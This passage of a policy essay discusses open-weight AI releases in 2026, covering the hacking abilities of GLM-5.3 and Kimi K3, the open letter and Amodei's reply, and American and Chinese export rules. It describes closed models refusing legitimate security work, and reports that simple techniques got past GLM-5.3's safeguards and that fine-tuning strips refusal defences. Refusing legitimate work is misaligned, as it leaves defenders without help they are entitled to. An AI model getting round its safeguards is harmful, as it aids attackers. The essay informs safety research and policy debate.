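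Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The reporters Baptista and Chen compared these with the company's figures for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

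Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious hackers, though they accepted that defenders can use the model too. Anthropic had given early access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived.

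Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but findings from two other organizations support its basic assessment. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular later found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

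The range of 64% to 100% is informative about people who use GLM-5.3 through a host, since they face whatever refusals Z.ai trained into it. It is less informative about people who hold the weights, because they could have removed stronger refusals too. Better safeguards would have made GLM-5.3 harder to misuse, but its hacking ability would still have been just as public.

#### Was there more harm?

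Lambert, who studies open models, saw little sign of damage at first. In early October, more than a month after the release, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated hacking but not created a new kind of danger. He added that people who warned about open weights had made a prediction that events could now disprove.

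Later that month, companies disclosed a burst of critical software flaws, which people began calling "Black October", and thieves were suspected to have stolen billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his position but admitted he was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" understates a long and costly period of repairs.

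The quiet September and the busy October are both weak evidence of whether GLM-5.3 has caused harm. Disclosed flaws can rise because attackers are finding more of them or because defenders are, and defenders normally have to disclose a flaw to get it fixed. People also use closed models to find flaws. To attribute harm to GLM-5.3, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used and whether another would have worked as well.

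Lambert also describes how much an attack requires to succeed. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. The Firefox flaw is serious, but a criminal would still have to bring people to the site before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

### Safeguards that survive downloading

If developers could make a model permanently unable to help with an attack, there would be less need for anyone to stop its release. Training a model to refuse doesn't achieve this, because the model keeps the dangerous knowledge and only learns not to share it. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with disappointing results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two defences that had looked durable in their inventors'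 tests and found that fairly small changes to how the defences were attacked could defeat them.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, as an attacker might, using up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if a user included it in the request or gave them a search tool, so filtering helps most with knowledge that is hard to find.

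Filtering also requires a developer to recognise the dangerous text among trillions of tokens, and some will slip through. Modular training is meant to get round this problem. The developer lets text labelled as covering a dangerous subject change only a designated part of the weights. Once training has begun to store the subject there, what the model learns from unlabelled text about it tends to be stored there too. The developer deletes that part before publishing the rest, and could keep the complete model for vetted customers.

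*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, removing its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method for making a finished model forget. When some of the text was wrongly labelled, the new method also removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering did. Anthropic has since worked on modular training with the company AE Studio, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the research promising.

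Nobody has shown that either method works on a model as large as K3. Both also suit biological dangers better than hacking, since most users of a general assistant will never need detailed virology. Hacking is harder to separate from useful abilities because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and programmers want a model that can do both. A developer can at least choose not to give a model extra training in attacks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

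These methods would change what an examiner has to check. The examiner could ask independent teams to try to restore the missing knowledge, much as OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it, and approve the release if the teams failed within a realistic budget. AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

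### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

K3's launch on 16 July 2026 started a public argument in the United States about restricting open-weight models. Reports suggested that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese ones. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and 20 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google also signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined.

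Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and opposes a ban.

| Question | Signatories | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
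| Should governments prohibit open weights? | No | No |
| Does broad access help defenders? | Yes, they need models comparable to the attackers' | It may well help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Do open weights make it easier to develop safeguards? | Yes, because many people can test and improve a model | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
| What should trigger restrictions? | "Real and demonstrated harms" | Mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model |
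| What should governments do about distillation? | Target unlawful extraction and leave the ordinary technique alone | Crack down on it when companies do it on an industrial scale |

#### Do defenders benefit?

An accident at Hugging Face gave the signatories a good example. OpenAI had unintentionally launched a cyberattack on the company, which used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defence after closed models failed to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes a milder version of the same problem, in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused a team's requests for security work. Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for example, flagged a request to scan OpenWorker.

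A filter can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers because both ask the same questions. Developers can give vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a small company attacked on a Sunday may not have been vetted. It could use a downloaded open-weight model without anyone's permission.

The signatories therefore have a strong point about access for hacking, but that doesn't mean defenders benefit more than attackers. A large technology company can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws in its own software and fix them within days. A town hall with old software and one technician will probably never run such a model, and its attackers need to find only one flaw.

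#### Single points of failure

The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. The American government's three-week shutdown of Fable 5 supports part of this argument.

But a hidden fault in a popular open-weight model is also a single point of failure, because it persists in copies and derivatives. Having several good models would reduce dependence on any one, and some could be closed. The theft argument is odder, because an open release also gives people the weights without the safeguards, which is what makes a stolen model dangerous.

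The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which many programmers inspect and improve. Outside examination of models has been valuable, but researchers can only partly decipher weights, whereas a programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can see the faulty line and send everyone a fix.

#### Biology

Amodei's strongest argument is about biology. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but no country can vaccinate its population that quickly, however good its own AI models are.

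There is much less public evidence on this than on hacking. AISI says its estimate of the lag covers only hacking. K3 did about as well as Muse Spark on tests of laboratory knowledge, but such tests don't show that a novice could do the work. Amodei himself presents the imbalance as a worry and wants rigorous tests to settle the question.

The case for requiring demonstrated harm before restricting a release is weakest for pandemics, because the demonstration would be the disaster that the restriction was supposed to prevent. The requirement makes sense for fraud or spam, where society can observe the damage and respond.

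#### What mandatory testing would involve

Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release for hacking, biological and alignment risks (the last being the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Since Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, he accepts that the testing would have to be global. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

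His post leaves open what would happen to a model that did badly. Suppose a rule barred the release of any model that could give criminals serious help. Anthropic could comply by putting filters around a dangerous model, but a developer releasing the weights of an equally capable model could not, because users can remove its protections. The rule would apply to both developers, yet it could in effect ban the most capable open-weight models. That may be the right result if the danger is real.

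Amodei makes a good case against the cruder idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. A bank in Ohio that runs K3 is unlikely to be the source of a cyberattack, and a gang abroad would ignore the ban.

### Commercial interests and regulatory capture

Almost everyone in this argument stands to gain from winning it, and restrictions would hurt most signatories' businesses. Open-weight models bring chip sales to Nvidia and cloud customers to Microsoft, and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face publish or distribute them. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which also signed, back start-ups that want cheap models to build on.

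Anthropic sells access to closed models, and K3 offers customers a cheaper alternative. A crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic from rivals that train on its models' answers. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal".

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves at the public's expense. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say safety rules could entrench the largest AI companies by making it harder for others to release models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, another DeepLearning.AI letter, says closed developers stepped up their lobbying because open-weight models had almost caught up.

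OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fully support either side's account. On 22 July, Axios grouped OpenAI with Anthropic as a critic of open models. OpenAI had signed the letter by early August, and on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. Signing required little of OpenAI, because the letter asks policymakers to hold back and doesn't ask any company to publish its best model.

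Outside observers see some merit in both the safety concern and the suspicion. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls Anthropic's fears about hacking credible, but adds that restricted access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems aren't inherently less secure and that American rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models. That is a real danger if only the United States runs a check, because it would bind Meta and Nvidia but not Z.ai.

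A rule's design is a better guide to whether it is good than its backers' motives, since a company can profit from a measure that also protects the public. A rule looks like regulatory capture if it makes small developers pay for expensive tests of harmless models, or if it covers only open models. Amodei's proposal, as he describes it, does neither. A test would deserve more suspicion if Anthropic had helped set the pass mark, and so would an industry plan to have no tests. Evidence from AISI and CAISI is valuable partly because neither sells a model, although the US government has instructed CAISI to examine Chinese models.

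### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Researchers can settle some of the dispute fairly soon. AISI can repeat its measurement of the lag for each new model and see whether open-weight models also catch up quickly after a large jump. Independent teams can attack filtered or modular models of realistic size and publish how much effort it took to restore the missing knowledge.

Whether broad access helps attackers or defenders more in hacking is a harder question, but still a factual one. Investigators could record which models attackers used whenever they can find out, and security agencies could track how often companies fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. If the share of flaws fixed in time fell after each major open-weight release, but not after closed ones, Amodei's side would have the stronger argument. A year or two of such records would be more persuasive than the count of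 flaws from a single October.

In biology, researchers can compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet, and measure how well each group completes harmless laboratory tasks that resemble dangerous ones. This would show whether a model removes a real obstacle, but not how many people want to cause a pandemic or how well governments would respond.

Even perfect data would not settle all of the disagreement. Two people could accept that a release gives ten million users a useful free tool and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to release the model. People also disagree about who has to prove what while the evidence is incomplete. The signatories want critics to demonstrate harm before governments restrict a model, while Amodei wants developers to test for danger before they release one.

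Amodei has the stronger case on that last point because a release can't be reversed, provided that the test is quick and covers only the strongest models. The K3 evaluation suggests that it can be quick. The two institutes published their preliminary findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service and four days before it released the weights. Nobody outside Moonshot had to approve the release based on those findings, and it went ahead on schedule.

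## What say do governments have over the release of weights?

Governments could stop developers on their own territory from publishing weights, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly done so. The American government has studied open weights, encouraged American companies to publish them, and discussed restricting Chinese weights. The Chinese government has also encouraged publication, but in October 2026 it began requiring companies to register some exports of AI technology. It also proposed a licence for publishing the most advanced models, though officials would grant it almost automatically. After weights are published, a government can still act against companies that host the model and people who misuse it, but it can no longer decide who gets a copy.

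### Where a state can intervene

| Point | Example of a measure | What it achieves once copies exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Limits on who may buy advanced chips | Slows the next model, but leaves existing copies alone |
| Before publication | A compulsory test or licence | Nothing for that model |
| Hosts and repositories | An order to remove the files or stop selling access | Makes very large models hard to use, with little effect on small ones |
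| Users | Criminal law, or rules for banks and hospitals | Still applies, if the authorities can find the user |

Before a model is trained, governments mainly control access to chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. In hacking, however, Britain's AI Security Institute judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be only four to seven months behind. Chip limits also apply regardless of a model's purpose, so they slow a model for reading X-rays as much as one for breaking into computers.

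Before a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can test the finished model and still prevent it from spreading. Testing needn't take long, as British and American testers had preliminary findings on Moonshot's K3 within a week. But officials need legal power over the developer, which the Chinese government has over Moonshot and the US government does not.

A government can also order a repository to delete a file, but people can easily get round this. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single company can take it down.

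Orders to hosts are more effective, at least against big models. NTIA points out that people tend to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where regulators can enforce the law. K3 needs at least twelve expensive chips, so an order to American hosts would cut off most of its American users. The same order would barely affect Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a good personal computer. Regulators therefore have more power over the strongest published models than people who call release irreversible suggest, while those models stay so large. But an attacker could buy access from a host in another country.

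Some critics of export controls on models would rather focus on hosts, the companies that provide access to the models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), for example, calls on governments to abandon the controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

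Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. Anthropic could comply with such an order for Claude, a closed model, by switching it off for European customers. Moonshot released the weights of K3, so it could take down its own download page but couldn't recall the copies people already have.

Laws that regulate users apply regardless of which model they use. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster used Claude, a private copy of K3 or no AI at all, and a regulator can forbid banks to use a model that failed an audit. These laws don't need the developer's cooperation. But they usually take effect after the harm is done, and police can rarely arrest a gang on another continent.

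### American policy up to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked NTIA what the government should do about powerful models with public weights. The agency received 332 comments and reported in July 2024. It looked at models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

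NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence of the risks, set thresholds for concern, and restrict access to models if the risks grew. It also recommended measuring how long open models took to catch up with closed ones. The British and American institutes have since measured this lag for hacking.

The report acknowledges a weakness in this plan: evidence for a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Monitoring a published model can justify holding back the next one, but the evidence comes too late to hold back the published model itself. The lag between closed and open models reduces the problem, because when a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, officials have some months to study it before anyone publishes weights with the same ability. They don't get that warning if an open-weight developer is the first to build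 a model with the ability.

NTIA gave the government no new power to act on what it learned. The Diffusion Rule, which followed six months later, did not restrict published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it before anyone had to comply.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models, which it treated as a way to spread American technology and values. It said that whether and how to release a model was fundamentally up to the developer, and that the government should create a supportive environment, for instance by making computing power easier for start-ups and universities to get. In practice both documents left the decision with developers, but NTIA had kept the option of restrictions, while the Action Plan aimed to increase the number of open models.

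### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

The strongest American intervention so far concerned closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Khawam explains that this included foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian programmer in Seattle. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

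Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The 6 July issue of a Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the Commerce Department's withdrawal of the order.

The order went beyond the usual idea of an export. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. When somebody in Paris uses Claude, the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's computers and only the answers cross the border. The Commerce Department still treated the access itself as needing a licence.

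Cheung and Wang's claim that Washington currently has no legal tool for controlling model weights is right about published weights but too broad, since the department had just used export law to shut down two closed models. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 in May, the June order would have achieved almost nothing, because American export rules exclude published technology and users would have had their own copies. The government had the most control over a company that had already restricted access to its strongest model. A developer that fears a similar order now has a reason to publish its weights, which officials presumably did not want.

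### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

In July 2026, American officials began to discuss restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press, some suggested export controls and other measures in retaliation for alleged distillation of closed American models. Cheung and Wang report talk of bans based on country of origin and of compulsory labels. Lawfare also reports proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table".

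These measures would have different effects. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American hosts from paying it a share of their revenue from K3, but the weights would remain public. Liability would probably lead Amazon or Microsoft to stop offering the model, but a large bank could keep running its own copy. A label would be milder than either, because it would leave the choice to buyers.

Derivative models would make any rule based on origin hard to apply. Most new derivatives on Hugging Face start from a Qwen model. If a company in Texas fine-tuned Qwen into an assistant for plumbers, a ban on Chinese models that covered the assistant would hurt an American business. If the ban exempted it, others could avoid the ban by fine-tuning Qwen slightly and renaming it. Officials would also have trouble proving where an unlabelled model came from.

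No general ban had taken effect by early December, when a DeepSeek model was still the most used on OpenRouter, an American marketplace. A ban would do little to prevent hacking, because attackers abroad would ignore it. It makes more sense as a trade measure to punish distillation, but if that is its purpose, officials should defend it on those grounds.

Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models. This seems right for ordinary models, but it is less persuasive for a model that could help start a pandemic, because the harm would depend much less on which country released the model than on whether it was released at all.

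Proposals in Congress in autumn 2026 included a bill to promote American open models and a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe ones. Promoting open models leaves the release decision with developers, while a power to block could take it away from them, but only if officials learned of a release beforehand. If officials could act only against models already on the market, they would have real control over Claude but very little over Muse Spark Open, because people could already have downloaded its weights.

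Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers, like other AI developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Developers of open-weight models would have to do most of that work before release, for example by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.

### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

China censors its internet, yet its government tolerates and even encourages the release of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. Cheung and Wang attribute this partly to a shortage of computing power. In 2025 America's four biggest technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI, compared with less than $40 billion for China's. A company with too few chips to serve users worldwide can publish its weights and let foreign hosts supply the computers. Moonshot had this problem when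 it launched K3.

Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, whose engineers can adapt a public model to their own hardware. Liang told investors that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so any gain from better software is valuable. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Gu Lingyun, a researcher at Peking University, described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

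The last two arguments explain why Beijing wants Chinese organisations to have the weights, but a developer could give them privately to Huawei and the army. Trade and foreign policy better explain publishing them worldwide. A product director at Z.ai said Americans "just don't accept your API" when a Chinese company offers one, so a model has to be open to get into the market at all. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body through which China promises to help developing countries. The law professor Zhang Huibin expects countries that take Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards with them. OpenAI made much the same argument for American models when it released gpt-oss.

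The Chinese government's support for open weights has limits. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping's speech in July called for security and control as well as openness. The government could certainly stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so Webster infers that officials judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable.

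Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will turn Chinese officials against open weights. Anyone who used a model to organise protests would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor messages. Hacking or biological weapons are more likely to change officials' minds, though they could require safer training instead of closing the weights. They may also think they have time, because Chinese developers are some months behind American ones and can first see what goes wrong with American models.

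Webster asked on 17 August whether Beijing would accept the release of a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Beijing did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 eight days later. By Z.ai's own figures, the model matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them.

### From three tiers to a draft rule

Chinese scholars had already proposed a more selective policy. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented there, with three tiers:

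- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file information with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not open core technology that affects national security, or would open it only to a limited, controlled group.

The court roundtable had no power to make law, and Chen's scheme left open how officials would distinguish a frontier model from a core one. Another scholar, Huang Li, suggested a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could be used to find system vulnerabilities. Taken literally, that would forbid publishing most good programming models, because programming involves finding flaws.

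A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people can afford to run the biggest models, and the United States, which can, already has stronger ones. The engineer overlooked hosting companies, which sell access to these models cheaply enough that an attacker doesn't need to own the chips.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

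### The October 2026 draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The commerce ministry told reporters that day that the draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities (商务部, 2026).

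The draft also restricts large models by size, with a threshold of two trillion weights, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists two further criteria: training that takes more than 10^26 calculations and ability that ranks in the world's top ten. It adds that the draft would ban the export of models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data".

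The top-ten test is odd for a legal threshold. A model's rank falls whenever competitors release better ones, so a developer might need a licence for a model in October but not for the same model in January. Counting weights is simpler, but a developer could avoid that threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

For a model in the restricted class, the treatment depends on how it goes abroad.

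| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Published the weights already | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Licence, which officials grant automatically |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence |

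K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is above the size threshold but outside the controls because Moonshot published it in July. A successor of the same size would need a licence. Officials would examine an application to install that successor privately at a bank in Frankfurt, but they would approve almost immediately an application to post the same file for everyone, including that bank. America's Diffusion Rule produced the same strange result by exempting publication altogether.

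The Chinese draft and the American order of June also differ on foreigners' use of hosted models. The Commerce Department demanded a licence for it, while the Chinese ministry says it isn't an export of the model. The Chinese approach suits companies that want foreign customers and is easier to enforce, since nobody has to check each user's nationality.

#### Registration and automatic licences

One part of the policy took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and to register any already under way. They must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. These requirements suit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and no price. But they also apply to licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which includes releasing it under an open licence.

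Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by state television, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing. The account has an interest in reassuring companies, so its report of six days of smooth registration is weak evidence of how officials would handle a difficult case. But it does show that officials were applying the registration requirement to open-weight releases as well as sales.

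The comment period closed on 15 November. Registration remains compulsory until a final catalogue takes effect.

An automatic licence is a much weaker control than the security assessment in Chen's middle tier. China's Ministry of Commerce describes the process as close to export on application, which leaves no obvious time for testing a model. Its explanation also makes no exception for vulnerability-finding technology, so a successor to GLM-5.3 could qualify for an automatic licence. Officials can't license technologies on the prohibited list.

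Even so, the draft would give the Chinese government advance notice of releases, which the US government lacks. Officials who know that a company is about to publish can ask it to wait, even if the rule makes approval automatic. The ministry also promises to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. It could later replace automatic licences with real examinations and use them to stop releases, and companies would already be used to applying.

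### Should a state have the final word?

Supporters of state control can argue that it is more democratic, because the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic can vote out an elected government. Shareholders can't replace Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, and the rest of the public has even less influence. A government can also force a developer to hand over test results, and its intelligence agencies may know which models criminals use. These are good reasons to distrust a rule that lets the developer alone decide whether to release weights.

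These arguments don't apply equally to every government. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where citizens can't vote the leadership out. Even a perfect democracy is accountable only to its own voters. If the US government blocked an American model, a clinic in Kenya that had planned to use it would have no say in the decision. The argument based on harm to outsiders is stronger, because it applies in any country where a developer can profit from a release while others bear the harm.

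#### Enforcement

Even if a government restricts publication, one employee with a large hard drive could leak a model the size of K3, and a legal penalty wouldn't retrieve the weights. Still, most releases come from a named company with offices, bank accounts and something to lose. Licensing would work well against Meta or Alibaba and poorly against an anonymous group, but only a few organisations can afford to train a model of that size.

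Export controls are a clumsy form of licensing for this purpose. Just Security points out that they would require a developer to check who its customers were, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. Because domestic use isn't an export, a safety rule should apply to publication itself, wherever the first person to download the file lives.

#### Free speech

In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000, in a similar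 case, another appeals court agreed that the constitution protects source code.

The publisher's case is harder to make for weights than for source code, because the judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code and exchange ideas in it. Nobody reads the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer could answer that AI researchers share their results by publishing weights. Either way, a law with clear criteria, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge would be easier to defend than one that gave an official open-ended power to refuse.

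A ban on Chinese models could fail for a related reason. The emergency law behind most American sanctions doesn't let the president block imports of information such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges halted the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok partly on that ground. A company that wanted to use K3 could try the same argument.

#### Political abuse

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it for political or commercial ends. Washington considered restricting Chinese models as retaliation in a commercial dispute. The June order, sent to Anthropic as a letter, cut off customers around the world from two products at short notice, in what Webster calls "a somewhat confused US effort to control access". In China, developers already train models to follow the official line on politics. Censors with a veto over publication could demand more of this, which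 would also affect users abroad who download the models.

Leaving the decision to companies doesn't remove this danger, because a government can pressure them in private. Public rules may even reduce it if officials must give reasons and a court can overrule them. American law could offer that protection, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese court overruling the party leadership on national security.

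#### Developers in other countries

If the United States stopped Meta from publishing a model, people could still download one from Moonshot or Z.ai. Opponents of regulation often conclude that the United States can't risk regulating because China won't. An essay in Lawfare calls this reasoning a fallacy. The October draft gives the essay some support, since China now has a registration system for these exports and the United States has none. But China's system automatically approves open releases, so it doesn't restrain anyone yet.

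No single government can control the supply of open-weight models, but the United States and China together nearly could, because almost all the developers that publish strong ones are American or Chinese. Mistral is the main exception. In September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. Both have reason to cooperate, since neither wants criminals to have a tool for shutting down hospitals and a pandemic would harm both.

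An agreement to examine the most capable models before publication would also be easier to check than most promises about AI. Governments can train a model in secret, and inspectors might never find it. But if a company published a model that had skipped the examination, anyone who downloaded it could see that the company had broken the agreement.

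## Could the public take part in the decision?

The public could take part in release decisions, but no design proposed or tried so far would let it overrule an unwilling company without a government's help. A review board can only advise a developer. Volunteers and public laboratories decide whether to release the models they build, but those models have been much weaker than the ones whose release is disputed.

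### What "democratising AI" can mean

Nobody outside Stability AI had a vote on whether to release the image generator Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company at the time, warned against having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", though Stability AI was also unelected. Publishing the weights let anybody with a good graphics card run the model.

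Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that people mean by the phrase:

- Democratising use means letting more people use AI.
- Democratising development means letting more people help to build and adapt it.
- Democratising profits means spreading the money it earns, for example through taxes or a company's binding promise to give away very large profits.
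- Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects some influence over how others build, use and share it.

Publishing a model's weights makes it much easier for people to use and develop the model, but it doesn't change who decides on releases. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can do almost anything with the copy, but had no say in whether Moonshot published it and has none in whether it publishes the next version. People whom criminals attack with K3 had no say in its release either.

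These aims can also conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that searches for new drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit from running it, and somebody could use it to search for poisons. If the public could vote, they might well let only approved laboratories run the tool and insist that everyone have access to the medicines. That decision would be more democratic even though fewer people would use the tool.

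Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, because wider access is good only if it suits the people it affects. This is a strong reply to companies that treat making a model downloadable as a way of giving the public a say. It is less clear that a majority should always get its way. For example, most Swiss people would lose nothing if nobody built a model that could write Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers.

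Researchers also use the word "democratization" loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that use it and found that 75% never stated a goal. In the rest, the goal was mainly to widen access and use.

Some companies have consulted the public on narrower questions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale for judging how democratic such exercises are. It counts Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. In Anthropic's project, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a chatbot. Neither company asked its panel whether to publish a model's weights.

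### Six questions for four designs

Four designs would go further. A review board would advise developers on releases. Under tiered release, how openly a model is released would depend on how safe it has proved to be. In a commons, the people who build a model would set its rules. A public developer would build models with public money.

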